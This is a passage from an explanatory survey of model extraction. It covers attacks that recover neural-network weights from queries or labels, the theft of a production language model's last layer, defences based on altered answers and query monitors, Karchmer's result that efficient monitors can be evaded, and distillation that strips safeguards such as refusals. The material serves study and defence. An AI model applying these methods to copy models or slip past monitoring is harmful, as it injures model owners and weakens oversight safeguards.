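But this experiment started with weights already known up to sign. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out that existing methods could not obtain those weights much beyond the third layer. Foerster and colleagues had tried to recover them in a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each. After 36 hours, they had recovered six of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer, and a similar attempt on the eighth layer recovered none.

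Liu and colleagues found two problems with the earlier method. A kink gives information only about weights from earlier neurons that are active at that point, so the attacker has to combine several kinks, and a poor selection leaves equations with no unique solution. The method also sometimes mistook kinks from deeper layers for kinks in the layer under attack. After correcting both problems, they recovered networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each from queries alone. An MNIST network took about 300 million queries and under two hours, and a CIFAR-10 network took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours.

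For the CIFAR-10 network, the attack recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but the copy had every weight it needed on only 73% of inputs. About 98% of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, so the 99.9% figure mostly reflects success on that layer. Some of the missing weights cannot be recovered by this method, however many queries it makes. Such a weight matters only when the two neurons it connects are both active, but every kink of the later neuron lies where the earlier one is inactive, so the kinks contain no information about the weight.

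The 73% also refers to inputs with coordinates anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. Nearly all of these look nothing like photographs, so the percentage for real images could be higher or lower. When Liu and colleagues doubled the width to 16 neurons, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

### Recovery from labels alone

These methods all need numerical outputs. An attacker who sees only hard labels can't detect a kink by crossing it, because the label is "dog" on both sides. However, the boundary between "dog" and "car" is also made of flat pieces, and it bends wherever a neuron switches. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) was the first to recover functionally equivalent networks from such boundaries. The attack's running time could grow exponentially, and the target networks had at most four hidden neurons.

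Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues gave a polynomial-time method in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024, presented at Eurocrypt 2025). The attacker follows the decision boundary from bend to bend. Each bend reveals a slice of the surface where some neuron switches on or off. Combining slices from the same neuron gives the whole surface, which determines the neuron's weights up to scale and sign. To find the sign, the attacker measures how far the boundary runs on each side of the surface before a deeper neuron bends it again. This distance tends to be shorter on the active side, where the neuron passes its changes on to later layers. The difference is modest, so a difficult neuron can take around 1,000 trials.

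Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. Their program computed slopes from the network's own weights instead of estimating them from labels, and it assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. They also left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which they expected to take weeks if done naively. The experiment is good evidence that the boundary's shape determines the weights, but a customer with only labels could not have carried it out as described.

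### Neurons that almost never switch

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, question the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. The attack gets information about a neuron only from inputs where the neuron switches between active and inactive, and some neurons rarely switch. Suppose a neuron in the second layer adds 0.5 times one first-layer output, 0.2 times another, and a constant of 0.1. First-layer outputs are never negative, so the sum is always at least 0.1 and no query can make the neuron inactive.

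An attacker can ignore neurons that are always inactive, because they add nothing to the output. An always-active neuron passes its value to every later layer, so an attacker who leaves it out recovers those layers incorrectly. Ito and colleagues trained accurate networks and found that, as depth increased, some neurons took exponentially many queries to switch between active and inactive. The original method fails if a neuron can never switch, even with exponentially many queries.

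How serious this is depends on how often training produces such neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no always-active ones in their trained networks, and Carlini and colleagues considered them rare. Their networks may have differed from those studied by Ito and colleagues, which had high accuracy. The hard-label target, for instance, classified only 52% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

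Ito and colleagues' remedy, cross-layer extraction, works without the neuron switching. While a neuron stays active, its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, which the next layer adds to everything else it receives. The kinks of next-layer neurons therefore reflect the combined effect of both layers, which the attacker can recover without separating the layers' contributions. The copy matches the target as long as the neuron stays in its usual state.

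This gives up exact recovery of the parameters but loses very little fidelity. An input that made the neuron switch could reveal a difference between the copy and the original, just as the secret combination of 64 fields would for a copy of the altered loan classifier. But if finding such an input takes exponentially many queries, ordinary use will almost never include one.

### The attacks of 2026

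In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo recovered trained deep networks using only their output labels, which the label-only experiment of 2025 had left undone. Their paper, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, covers networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained to classify MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images. The copies gave the same label as the targets on more than 98% of 100,000 random Gaussian points. These points were not images, so the figure does not directly measure agreement on pictures of digits or clothes.

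They made this possible by finding signs without further queries. A neuron's weights help set the direction of the decision boundary only on the neuron's active side, so the angle between the boundary and the weights varies more on that side. The attacker can compute these angles from bends already collected. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, 50 bends per neuron gave the right sign for 506 of the 510 neurons tested in layers two to five.

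Sorting the bends by neuron was another obstacle. The 2025 method compared pairs of bends with a slow calculation on large matrices. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, derive an approximate weight vector from each bend and check whether two such vectors are nearly parallel. For 2,000 bends, this cut the sorting time from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. For 100,000 bends in the first layer of the 832-neuron network, their method took six hours, and they estimated that the old one would have taken about 94 years. However, they still used the network's internal slopes to find the bends.

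The same paper extends label-only recovery to convolutional networks with max pooling, a common design for image recognition. A convolutional layer applies one small filter, a grid of weights, at every position in the image. Max pooling then keeps only the largest result in each small area. Pooling adds a new kind of kink where a different position starts to give the largest result. But because every position uses the same filter, the attacker can combine kinks from the whole image. Chen and colleagues recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network from the 1990s, with about 2.1 billion queries in under 13 hours.

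Most recovery attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for convolutional networks. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small patch of pixels, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. The attacker can infer the filter's size and how far it moves at each step from the pattern of zeros, and the number of filters from repeated values. The method identified the architecture of every network in the paper's tests, from either logits or labels, with few additional queries.

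### The last layer of a production language model

None of these attacks works on a commercial language model, but a simpler one has recovered part of such a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked the last layer, which turns the model's hidden state into logits. The hidden state is a list of *h* numbers computed from the prompt. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix *W* that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

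logits = *W* × hidden state.

The hidden state's length, *h*, is much smaller than the number of logits. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If *h* were 2, every list of logits would be a weighted sum of the same two columns of *W*. Two prompts would normally give two independent lists, and every further list would be a combination of those. An attacker can therefore find *h* by collecting logits for more prompts until the number of independent lists stops rising. The same calculation gives *W*, up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that the earlier layers could absorb.

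This low rank concerns only the next token, whereas the logit rank that Golowich and colleagues study covers whole continuations.

OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the full list of logits by raising a few tokens at a time into the top five.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with the company's permission. The attack on ada took fewer than 20 million queries and cost 4 dollars, and the attack on babbage took fewer than 40 million and cost 12. OpenAI confirmed the hidden sizes, 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The paper's attack also found the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish. The paper estimates that recovering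 the last layer would cost about 2,000 dollars for one version and about 8,000 for the other. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The last layer holds a small share of a model's parameters, about 131 million of roughly 7 billion (2%) in LLaMA 7B. It could be extracted because it is linear and directly produces the model's answers, much like the linear models that anyone can extract by solving equations. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layer before it.

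They gave five reasons why the kink-based attacks do not carry over to production language models.

- Prompts consist of tokens, which an attacker cannot change by a tiny amount.
- The models use smoother functions than ReLU, which have no kinks.
- They include components such as attention that the attacks cannot handle.
- They are far larger than any network recovered so far.
- The services return numbers with limited precision.

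Researchers have since attacked some networks with other activation functions, as Chen and colleagues note in their 2026 paper, but the other obstacles remain.

### Why the hardness theorems still hold

These recoveries are consistent with the proof that no efficient learner can copy every constant-depth ReLU network from queries. The attacks work only if the attacker can find and measure the network's kinks. In the networks built for that proof, a penalty holds the output at zero wherever the inner network's values change, so the kinks of the inner neurons never appear in the output.

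Jagielski and colleagues give another example of kinks that affect the output but are too rare to find, like the secret combination on the loan form. A network only 30 neurons wide can return zero unless ten 8-bit pixels take particular values, and an attacker may need about 256¹⁰, or 10²⁴, queries to find the exception. They also prove that checking whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights, so an attacker could have a perfect copy and no practical way to confirm it.

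Other hardness results don't apply because they restrict the learner. Blum and Rivest showed in 1993 that deciding whether a network of three neurons fits a given set of examples is NP-complete. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that their attacker chooses the inputs and so probably avoids this hardness. The proof that random deep networks are hard for statistical queries doesn't cover kink-based attacks, which compare individual answers on either side of a kink. Averages over many examples would hide the difference between those answers.

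The trained networks studied so far mostly resemble the easy cases. Their neurons switch often enough for an attacker to find them, particularly in the first few layers. In deeper layers, as in the hard cases, some neurons almost never switch and some weights can't be recovered from any kink. These can prevent exact recovery, but the rarest of them hardly affect a copy's fidelity.

### How far the recovered networks are from deployed ones

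Attacks that use numerical outputs generally assume that those outputs have 64-bit precision and that the attacker can change inputs by tiny amounts. An image service that accepts ordinary image files allows only 256 values per colour in each pixel, which is far too coarse to measure slopes around most kinks. Label-only attacks don't require precise outputs, but they still require precise inputs.

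The targets are also much smaller and less capable than deployed models. The network with 935,370 parameters is among the largest in this literature, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 52%, compared with 99.5% for a leading image model that Carlini and colleagues cite. The deep trained networks completely recovered from queries alone have so far had layers of only 8 or 16 neurons.

Training a copy works on far larger targets. Jagielski and colleagues used it on an image classifier with 193 million parameters that Facebook had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They trained a copy on the classifier's outputs for 1.3 million public images, and the right class was among the copy's top five predictions 94.3% of the time. The target scored 97.2% on the same measure, and the same kind of network trained on the ordinary labels scored 93.7%.

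Exact recovery is expensive by comparison. At Amazon's 2016 price, the 930 million queries for the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, which has only about 25,000 weights, would cost about $93,000. Recovering the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 would cost about $209,000. An attacker with the model on a phone would pay nothing for the queries but would still face the limits on precision and size.

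## Whether altering answers or watching queries can prevent extraction

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the owner answers every query truthfully and ignores the pattern of queries. An owner could instead alter some answers, or watch the queries and cut off customers who seem to be extracting the model. Both defences are difficult because honest customers use the same interface as attackers.

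### Random errors

Suppose the lender's server reverses each verdict with probability 40%. This defence hurts the customer more than the attacker, because a customer who asks once has to rely on that answer, while an attacker can repeat each query and take a majority vote, as with noisy parity.

In their Proposition 1, Chandrasekaran and colleagues turn this idea into a general attack. It starts from any learner that extracts a class with *q* queries and confidence 1 − δ when the answers are correct. Suppose the server now answers wrongly with probability at most ρ, where ρ is below one half, and makes a fresh random choice each time. The attacker runs the same learner but replaces each query with a batch of identical ones and gives the learner the majority answer. The copy is as accurate as before, with confidence 1 − 2δ, and the attack uses

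8/(1 − 2ρ)² × *q* × ln(*q*/δ) queries.

The first factor grows as ρ approaches one half, because a narrow majority takes more votes to detect. The logarithm makes each batch large enough that all *q* majorities are probably correct. The second δ comes from the small chance that one of them is wrong.

The halfspace with 64 inputs took 900 truthful answers to extract. With δ = 0.05 and Amazon's 2016 price, the formula gives these figures for a server that makes random errors.

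| Share of answers that are wrong | Queries that are enough | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110,000 | $11 |
| 30% | 441,000 | $44 |
| 40% | 1.8 million | $176 |
| 49% | 176 million | $17,600 |

The formula overstates the number of queries needed. At 40% noise it allows about 1,960 repeats of each query, but about 360 would be enough, which makes the total roughly 324,000 queries.

An attacker can do much better by using a learner designed for noise. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried one that splits a problem with 64 inputs into 63 smaller problems and combines the solutions. The attacker knew the noise rate in advance. When 40% of the answers were wrong, the learner recovered the halfspace with 36,546 queries, which would cost $3.65, compared with 9 cents without noise. The slowest runs took about 20 minutes.

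With more than two classes, voting can work despite even more noise. If a ten-class server is right only 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, each wrong class comes up less than 7% of the time, so the right answer is still the most frequent.

The proposition requires fresh noise each time a query is repeated. If the server always gives the same answer to the same application, the attacker can instead change the applicant's income by a dollar each time, which almost never changes the true verdict but draws fresh noise. Learners that tolerate independent noise in random examples do not need to repeat queries.

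### Errors near the border

An attacker searching for a classifier's border sends more and more queries close to it, so an owner might concentrate the errors there. In 2014, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed such a defence, in which the server learns a distribution of similar, accurate halfspaces and draws a new one for each query. The halfspaces give the same answer for applicants far from the border but often give different answers for those near it.

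For example, a lender might draw a new income threshold for each query from a bell curve centred on $30,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000. An applicant who earns $40,000 is practically certain of approval, but one who earns $30,010 is refused 49.6% of the time. At that error rate, the first factor in Proposition 1 is about 125,000. A binary search soon reaches incomes this close to the centre, and a single misleading answer can make it continue in the wrong half of the range.

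Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that this defence stopped their query-based learners. Most of the inputs the learners constructed lay very close to the border, where the server was wrong about half the time. For some inputs it was wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote would have given the wrong label, and the attacker could not tell which inputs these were.

A passive attacker can avoid the problem by not searching for the border. Against the lender, this attacker sends 1,000 applications with incomes spaced $100 apart, from $0 to $100,000, and counts the refusals. If there are 300, the threshold is about $30,000. The lender refuses some applicants just above the threshold and approves some just below it, but these errors roughly cancel, and the estimate is typically off by about $240. Halving that error takes four times as many queries.

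The passive algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues applies the same principle to many inputs. It queries inputs in random directions, adds up those labelled +1 and subtracts those labelled −1. The resulting vector has approximately the same direction as the hidden weights. Reducing the error in the weights to about 0.1 took at most 10,000 queries ($1 worth), and reducing it to about 0.001 took around 10 million ($1,000 worth).

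The defence therefore made a precise copy far harder to extract but barely hindered an attacker who wanted a rough one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that there may be "no free lunch", meaning that an owner might have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction. They still consider input-dependent noise the most promising kind.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reported no notable loss of accuracy for honest users, which is plausible if few real inputs lie near the border. But borderline applicants bear nearly all of the loss. The lender could refuse an application one day and approve the same one the next, and anyone who noticed this could keep applying until the lender approved.

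A newer defence applies a similar idea to services that predict the costs or benefits of several options and return the best one, such as a video to recommend. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) alters decisions only near the boundary between options. It proves an upper bound on users' losses and, for some attackers, a lower bound on the copy's expected error. It does not analyse attackers who explicitly model the defence, leaving them to future work.

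### Errors designed for a particular learner

Wang and colleagues, who copied the text classifiers mentioned earlier, compare defences in a framework they call model privacy. It uses two measures.

- **Utility loss** is the average error that the defence adds to an honest user's answers. For numerical answers, this is the squared difference between the altered answer and the true one.
- **Privacy level** is the error of the attacker's copy after *n* queries, when the attacker uses the best method from a given set and the target is the hardest in its class.

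A fair comparison of defences measures the privacy level each one gives at the same utility loss. In most of the analysis, honest users and attackers send inputs from the same distribution, so the owner cannot tell them apart by their queries.

The results depend on how the attacker learns. One attacker in the analysis uses *k*-nearest neighbours, which predicts the answer for a new input by averaging the answers to the *k* most similar queries. Another fits a polynomial and chooses its degree by a statistical criterion. In the table, *U* is the utility loss.

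| Alteration | Error of the nearest-neighbour copy | Error of the polynomial copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shrinks towards zero | Zero after enough queries |
| Independent noise | Shrinks towards zero | About *U*/*n* |
| The same constant added to every answer | About *U* | About *U* |
| Order Disguise | – | Can be many times *U* |

Independent noise fails because both attackers average it away, but averaging does not remove a constant error. If the lender adds $1,000 to every credit limit, the copy's limits will be $1,000 too high however many answers the attacker collects. Wang and colleagues prove that no defence with the same utility loss can do better against nearest neighbours by more than a constant factor. However, adding a constant makes the copy only about as wrong as the answers honest customers receive, and an attacker who learned a single true limit could calculate the error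 and subtract it.

The Order Disguise defence does more damage to the attacker's copy than to the answers. It adds errors that follow a polynomial of higher degree than the real model, so the attacker's criterion for choosing a degree selects one that is too high. The copy then fits the collected answers well but predicts badly elsewhere. In a simulation with a quadratic target, Order Disguise was the only one of five defences for which the copy's error exceeded the utility loss. The defender has to know that the attacker is choosing a polynomial this way, and an attacker who already knew that the target was quadratic would not need to choose a degree.

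When the owner doesn't know the attacker's method, Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise with a long memory, in which the error in one answer is correlated with the errors in many others. Averaging removes such noise slowly. For a function of one input with a limited slope, 1,000 times as many answers reduce the copy's squared error by a factor of 100 if the noise is independent. If the correlation between errors declines very slowly, the same increase might only halve the part of the error that the correlation causes. The defense works best when all the queries arrive together and the server can correlate errors between similar inputs. If the attacker sends queries one at a time and expects immediate replies, the server can only correlate errors in order of arrival, which may be less effective.

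For linear classifiers that return labels, the analysis agrees with Proposition 1. Flipping each label independently with any fixed probability below one half does not change the rate at which the copy's error falls, which is still proportional to 1/*n*. But moving the border by a fixed amount causes an error that does not vanish as *n* grows.

Wang and colleagues also tested the theory on a model that detects hate speech, trained on about 160,000 comments by Wikipedia editors. If a human label and a query each cost one cent, labelling those comments would cost over 1,000 dollars. Without a defence, 10 dollars' worth of queries gave a copy with 90% of the original's performance. An attacker who used comments from a different collection needed about 50 dollars' worth. Randomly shuffling some of the model's output probabilities did little to hinder the attack, and an earlier method that made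 confident answers less confident didn't help much either.

Their own defence, Misleading Shift, raises the probability of whichever class is most common among the queries. The attackers in the experiment trained their copies directly on the altered probabilities, and the copies labelled almost every comment the same way. But the shift changes every answer by a fixed rule that keeps the comments in the same order. For example, it might turn a 70% probability of "toxic" into 24% and a 50% probability into 12%. An attacker who had some correctly labelled comments might notice the pattern and lower the cut-off for "toxic". An honest customer who kept the usual cut-off of 50% would miss the comment whose probability fell from 70% to 24%.

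### Attackers who undo the alterations

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested defences against attackers who know how the server alters its answers. In one of the paper's attacks, the attacker applies the defence to many possible original answers, keeps those whose altered versions match what the server returned, and averages them. The attacker then trains a copy of the model on these averages.

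In one experiment, the target classified photographs of 200 bird species, and an attack on the undefended target produced a copy with 71.3% accuracy. An earlier defence, MAD, alters the probabilities to steer the copy's training in the wrong direction. It reduced the accuracy of a simple attack's copy to 49.9%, but the accuracy rose to 71.2% when the attacker first reconstructed the original answers. One version of ModelGuard had a similar weakness. The copy's accuracy was 32.1% without reconstruction and 67.7% with it.

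The stronger version, ModelGuard-S, sorts similar answers into groups and returns one representative answer for each group. An attacker who knows the method can identify the group but not the original answer within it. The same input always gets the same representative, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information. Tang and colleagues set MAD and both versions of ModelGuard to leave the top class unchanged and to limit the total change in the probabilities to at most 1, out of a possible 2.

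The table gives the accuracy of the best copy the attacks produced. The main attacks used 50,000 photographs as queries, and the attacker knew the target's architecture.

| Data set | Target | Copy, no defence | Copy, MAD | Copy, ModelGuard-S | Copy, top label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 85.7% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 82.2% | 71.3% | 71.2% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
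| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 87.9% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

ModelGuard-S protects about as well as returning only the top label, which makes sense because both defences remove information that no amount of computation can restore. The advantage of ModelGuard-S is that customers still get approximate probabilities, but these can hide the model's uncertainty. For example, if the model assigns a picture a 70% probability of showing a cat and 25% of showing a dog, the customer might receive 95% for cat. A customer who sends doubtful cases to a person for checking would not send this one.

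Neither defence prevents extraction. The bird classifier's copy became much worse, but the CIFAR-10 copy lost only 2.5 percentage points. *ADS-C* (2026) notes that attackers can train a network to reverse any alteration that is a fixed function of the input. *Let Them Steal* (2026) says that stronger alterations harm honest users more, which makes such alterations hard to deploy where quality matters.

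### Complete and sound monitors

An owner who does not want to degrade the answers can monitor the queries instead. Many detectors compare a customer's queries with ordinary traffic and raise an alarm if the two differ. They may catch an attacker who sends noise or impossible values, such as a nine-hundred-year career, but Tang and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that an attacker's queries will differ from an honest user's. *MISLEADER* (2025) makes the same criticism of most existing defences. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tests ten defences on language models, including three query detectors, and finds that the defences' effectiveness varies with the attack.

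Such experiments can show that a monitor catches particular attacks, but not that it would catch every one. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, asks whether any monitor could be proved to do so. The paper covers monitors that try to detect extraction from the distribution of a customer's queries, and defines two properties.

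- A monitor is **complete** if honest customers can use the model freely.
- A monitor is **sound** if it catches attackers and prevents them from extracting the model.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A monitor that accepts everyone is complete, and one that rejects everyone is sound.

One way to get both relies on hardness of learning. Suppose honest customers send inputs drawn from a known distribution, and the model is infeasible to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries. The argument for a secure monitor would then have three steps.

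1. The monitor accepts only customers whose queries look like random draws from the honest distribution.
2. An accepted customer therefore gets roughly what a learner gets from random examples.
3. No efficient algorithm can learn the model from random examples, so no accepted customer can copy it.

The hardness has to hold on average, for a typical model of the kind the owner uses, and not just for a few functions in the class that the owner's model may not resemble.

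This argument does not work for a model that is easy to learn from random examples. An attacker needs 90 realistic applications to copy the lender's income threshold. A rival lender with genuine applicants would send the same queries for honest reasons, so a complete monitor has to accept both. Monitoring could therefore provably protect only models that the owner could not have obtained by efficiently training on random examples with exact labels. The owner might have designed such a model by hand or learned it by making its own queries.

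### Karchmer's negative theorem

The second step of the argument has a gap. A monitor that runs in a reasonable time can apply only a limited range of tests, so queries that an attacker chose deliberately can still pass as random. The attacker may then learn more from the answers than from random examples.

Karchmer proves that, for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, an efficient monitor that satisfies a basic form of completeness cannot also be sound, so it cannot rule out extraction. The proof assumes, as cryptographers believe, that learning parity with noise is subexponentially hard, meaning roughly that solving it takes time at least 2 to the power *n*^*c*, for some constant *c* between 0 and 1. This is a stronger assumption than that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but no known algorithm contradicts it.

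The result applies to any monitor that runs efficiently and accepts honest customers, so a more sensitive statistical test or a larger neural network would fail too. The result also holds for attackers who choose all their queries in advance, so checking whether queries depend on earlier answers would not help.

Hard learning problems limit what a monitor can learn about an attacker. This is a surprising use of a hardness assumption, because such problems also limit what the attacker can learn from ordinary examples and so might have been expected to protect models.

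The theorem shows that for any such monitor there is an attack that defeats it, but a detector may still catch the cruder attacks that most people would attempt. The resources needed for the attack in the theorem are polynomial but can still be large, as the bounds for language models showed. An owner might also stop more attackers by giving up completeness, that is, by rejecting some honest customers.

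### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not cover models that no small decision tree can compute. Some of these, such as pseudorandom functions, need no monitor because no efficient attacker can extract them even when the server answers every query. Others, such as halfspaces, can be learned from random examples, so no complete monitor can protect them. For models between these extremes, such as large trained networks, the theorem does not settle whether a monitor could be both complete and sound.

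The distribution of honest queries matters too. Karchmer extends the underlying method to certain distributions in which the fields of the input are independent of one another, but only for functions that depend on very few fields, around ten on a form with 1,000. Fields on real forms are seldom independent. For example, people with high incomes tend to have larger loans.

An owner can also screen customers using information other than their queries. A lender could require customers to prove that they are licensed businesses, or refuse to serve direct competitors. The theorem does not apply to such checks, because they do not have to distinguish honest queries from dishonest ones. Without them, an attacker may be able to open several accounts. Tang and colleagues point out that defences which track how much each user has learned cannot stop attackers who divide the queries among themselves.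 Fifty accounts with 1,000 queries each provide the 50,000 answers that the attacks on ModelGuard used. An attacker who fixes the queries in advance can use all the accounts at once.

A limit on the total number of answers works differently, because it restricts the attacker even when every query looks innocent. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control, derives a limit from learning theory. To prevent extraction to within ε, with δ as the allowed chance of failure, the owner must release fewer than

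*c*(*d* + log(1/δ))/ε² answers,

where *d* measures the complexity of the model's class and *c* is a constant. For a class with *d* = 64, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 670,000 times *c*. Staying below this limit is necessary but may be far from sufficient, since 900 queries were enough to copy the halfspace with 64 inputs much more precisely.

*QUEEN* (2024) limits the number of honest answers only for queries in a sensitive region of the input space, and relates that number to the copy's error using a bound like those of PAC learning. Customers whose queries are less revealing could therefore still get honest answers. However, lower bounds in learning theory usually apply to the hardest function or distribution in a class, so a particular company's model may be easier to copy than such a bound suggests.

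Owners can also require more work or money for each answer. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, which leaves the answers unchanged. How much either measure helps depends on how many answers an honest customer needs compared with an attacker. To make the 900-query attack on the halfspace cost 10,000 dollars, the owner would have to charge about 11 dollars a query. A bank might pay that for advice on a mortgage, but hardly anyone would pay it to check an email for spam.

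## What the copying of commercial language models shows

Companies that sell access to language models use several of these defences, but some of them say that rivals have still copied their models' skills through distillation. These models are far larger than any network that researchers have recovered exactly. Controlled experiments show fairly clearly what distillation can transfer. It is harder to establish how much distillation has happened without permission, because most of the evidence comes from the companies making the complaints.

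### Training on another model's answers

To distil a language model, a developer collects prompts, such as programming problems, sends them to the target and records the answers. Many models also write out the reasoning that leads to their final answer, and the developer records that too if the service reveals it. The developer then trains another model, called the student, on the recorded text.

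Training makes the recorded answers more probable. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, it reduces

loss = −Σₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token to which the student gave a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 1% adds about 4.6. Each token works like a hard label, so an answer of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 labels, though they are far from independent. Averaged over all the answers the target might give, the loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and student plus a constant. A student that minimised it perfectly would therefore match the target's probabilities on those prompts.

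The loss does not constrain what the student does with other prompts, just as a PAC guarantee covers only the distribution the inputs were drawn from. A student trained on programming answers may write legal letters exactly as it did before. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. A developer who does this wants accuracy on those skills, and fidelity to the target hardly matters.

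A student can fail to learn the original model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that models distilled from its Claude models without permission are unlikely to keep safeguards such as refusals to help develop biological weapons. If no prompts are about weapons, the recorded answers contain no such refusals for the student to learn from.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), however, reports from the company's own research that a distilled student can help with dangerous work in biology or computer security even when the recorded exchanges hardly mention those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student picking up general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task.

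A developer can also use the target to grade the student's answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to give the kinds of answer that received high grades. These queries are adaptive because the student's answers depend on the grades it has already received.

### How much data it takes

In early experiments, reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the trained models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had picked up ChatGPT's style rather than its knowledge, and on tests of knowledge and programming they closed little or none of the gap unless the data covered the task heavily. Training a better base model on the data helped more than collecting more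 of it.

Reasoning proved easier to transfer. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions chosen from a pool of 59,000, each paired with the reasoning and answer of one of Google's Gemini models. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, only one more correct answer than training on the chosen 1,000, while training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave 36.7%.

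A thousand worked solutions can't contain much mathematics. The base model had presumably already learned most of what it needed, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used far more examples to copy its own reasoning model, R1. It produced 800,000 examples with R1 and trained several open models on them (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The students below all belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

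| Model | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Student with 32 billion | 72.6% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% |

The examples were the same each time, so the differences come from the students. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers, and it reached only 47.0%. Using R1's answers evidently saved a good deal of training as well as labelling, which counts against the view that extraction saves only on labels. But the developer still had to supply the prompts, a capable base model and the computing power. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, also says that a student's abilities depend partly on the number of outputs obtained and the computing power available for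 training.

A student of this size scored about 16 percentage points higher with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples than with the 1,000 examples of *s1*. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but they suggest that early examples each raise the score far more than later ones.

### What the hidden reasoning is worth

Some companies now withhold the full reasoning and return only a summary, because the reasoning can teach a student model more than the answer alone. A student trained on "47 × 36 = 1,692" learns one fact. If the text also shows that 47 × 30 = 1,410, 47 × 6 = 282 and 1,410 + 282 = 1,692, the student has an example of a method that works for other numbers.

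Seeing a model's working as well as its final answers can make a function much easier to learn. No known algorithm can efficiently learn noisy parity from random inputs and final answers alone. But suppose a model that computes a noisy parity of 200 bits also writes a correct running total after each bit. When a bit is 1, the total changes if that bit is in the subset and stays the same if it isn't, so each random example settles about half of the bits. After 15 examples, the chance that any bit remains unsettled is about 0.6%. A passive learner can therefore find the subset without the chosen queries it would otherwise need.

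The measured difference is smaller for real reasoning, which is much messier than a running total. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, Anthropic compared student models trained on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. The student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while the one trained on summaries solved 71.8%, or 43 fewer problems.

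OpenAI found a difference in the same direction on cybersecurity tests. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), it trained the same base model on either exact reasoning or summaries with final answers, and the models trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher. Withholding the reasoning therefore makes each answer less useful to a distiller, but a student model that solves 71.8% of the tasks can still program well.

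### What American companies and agencies allege

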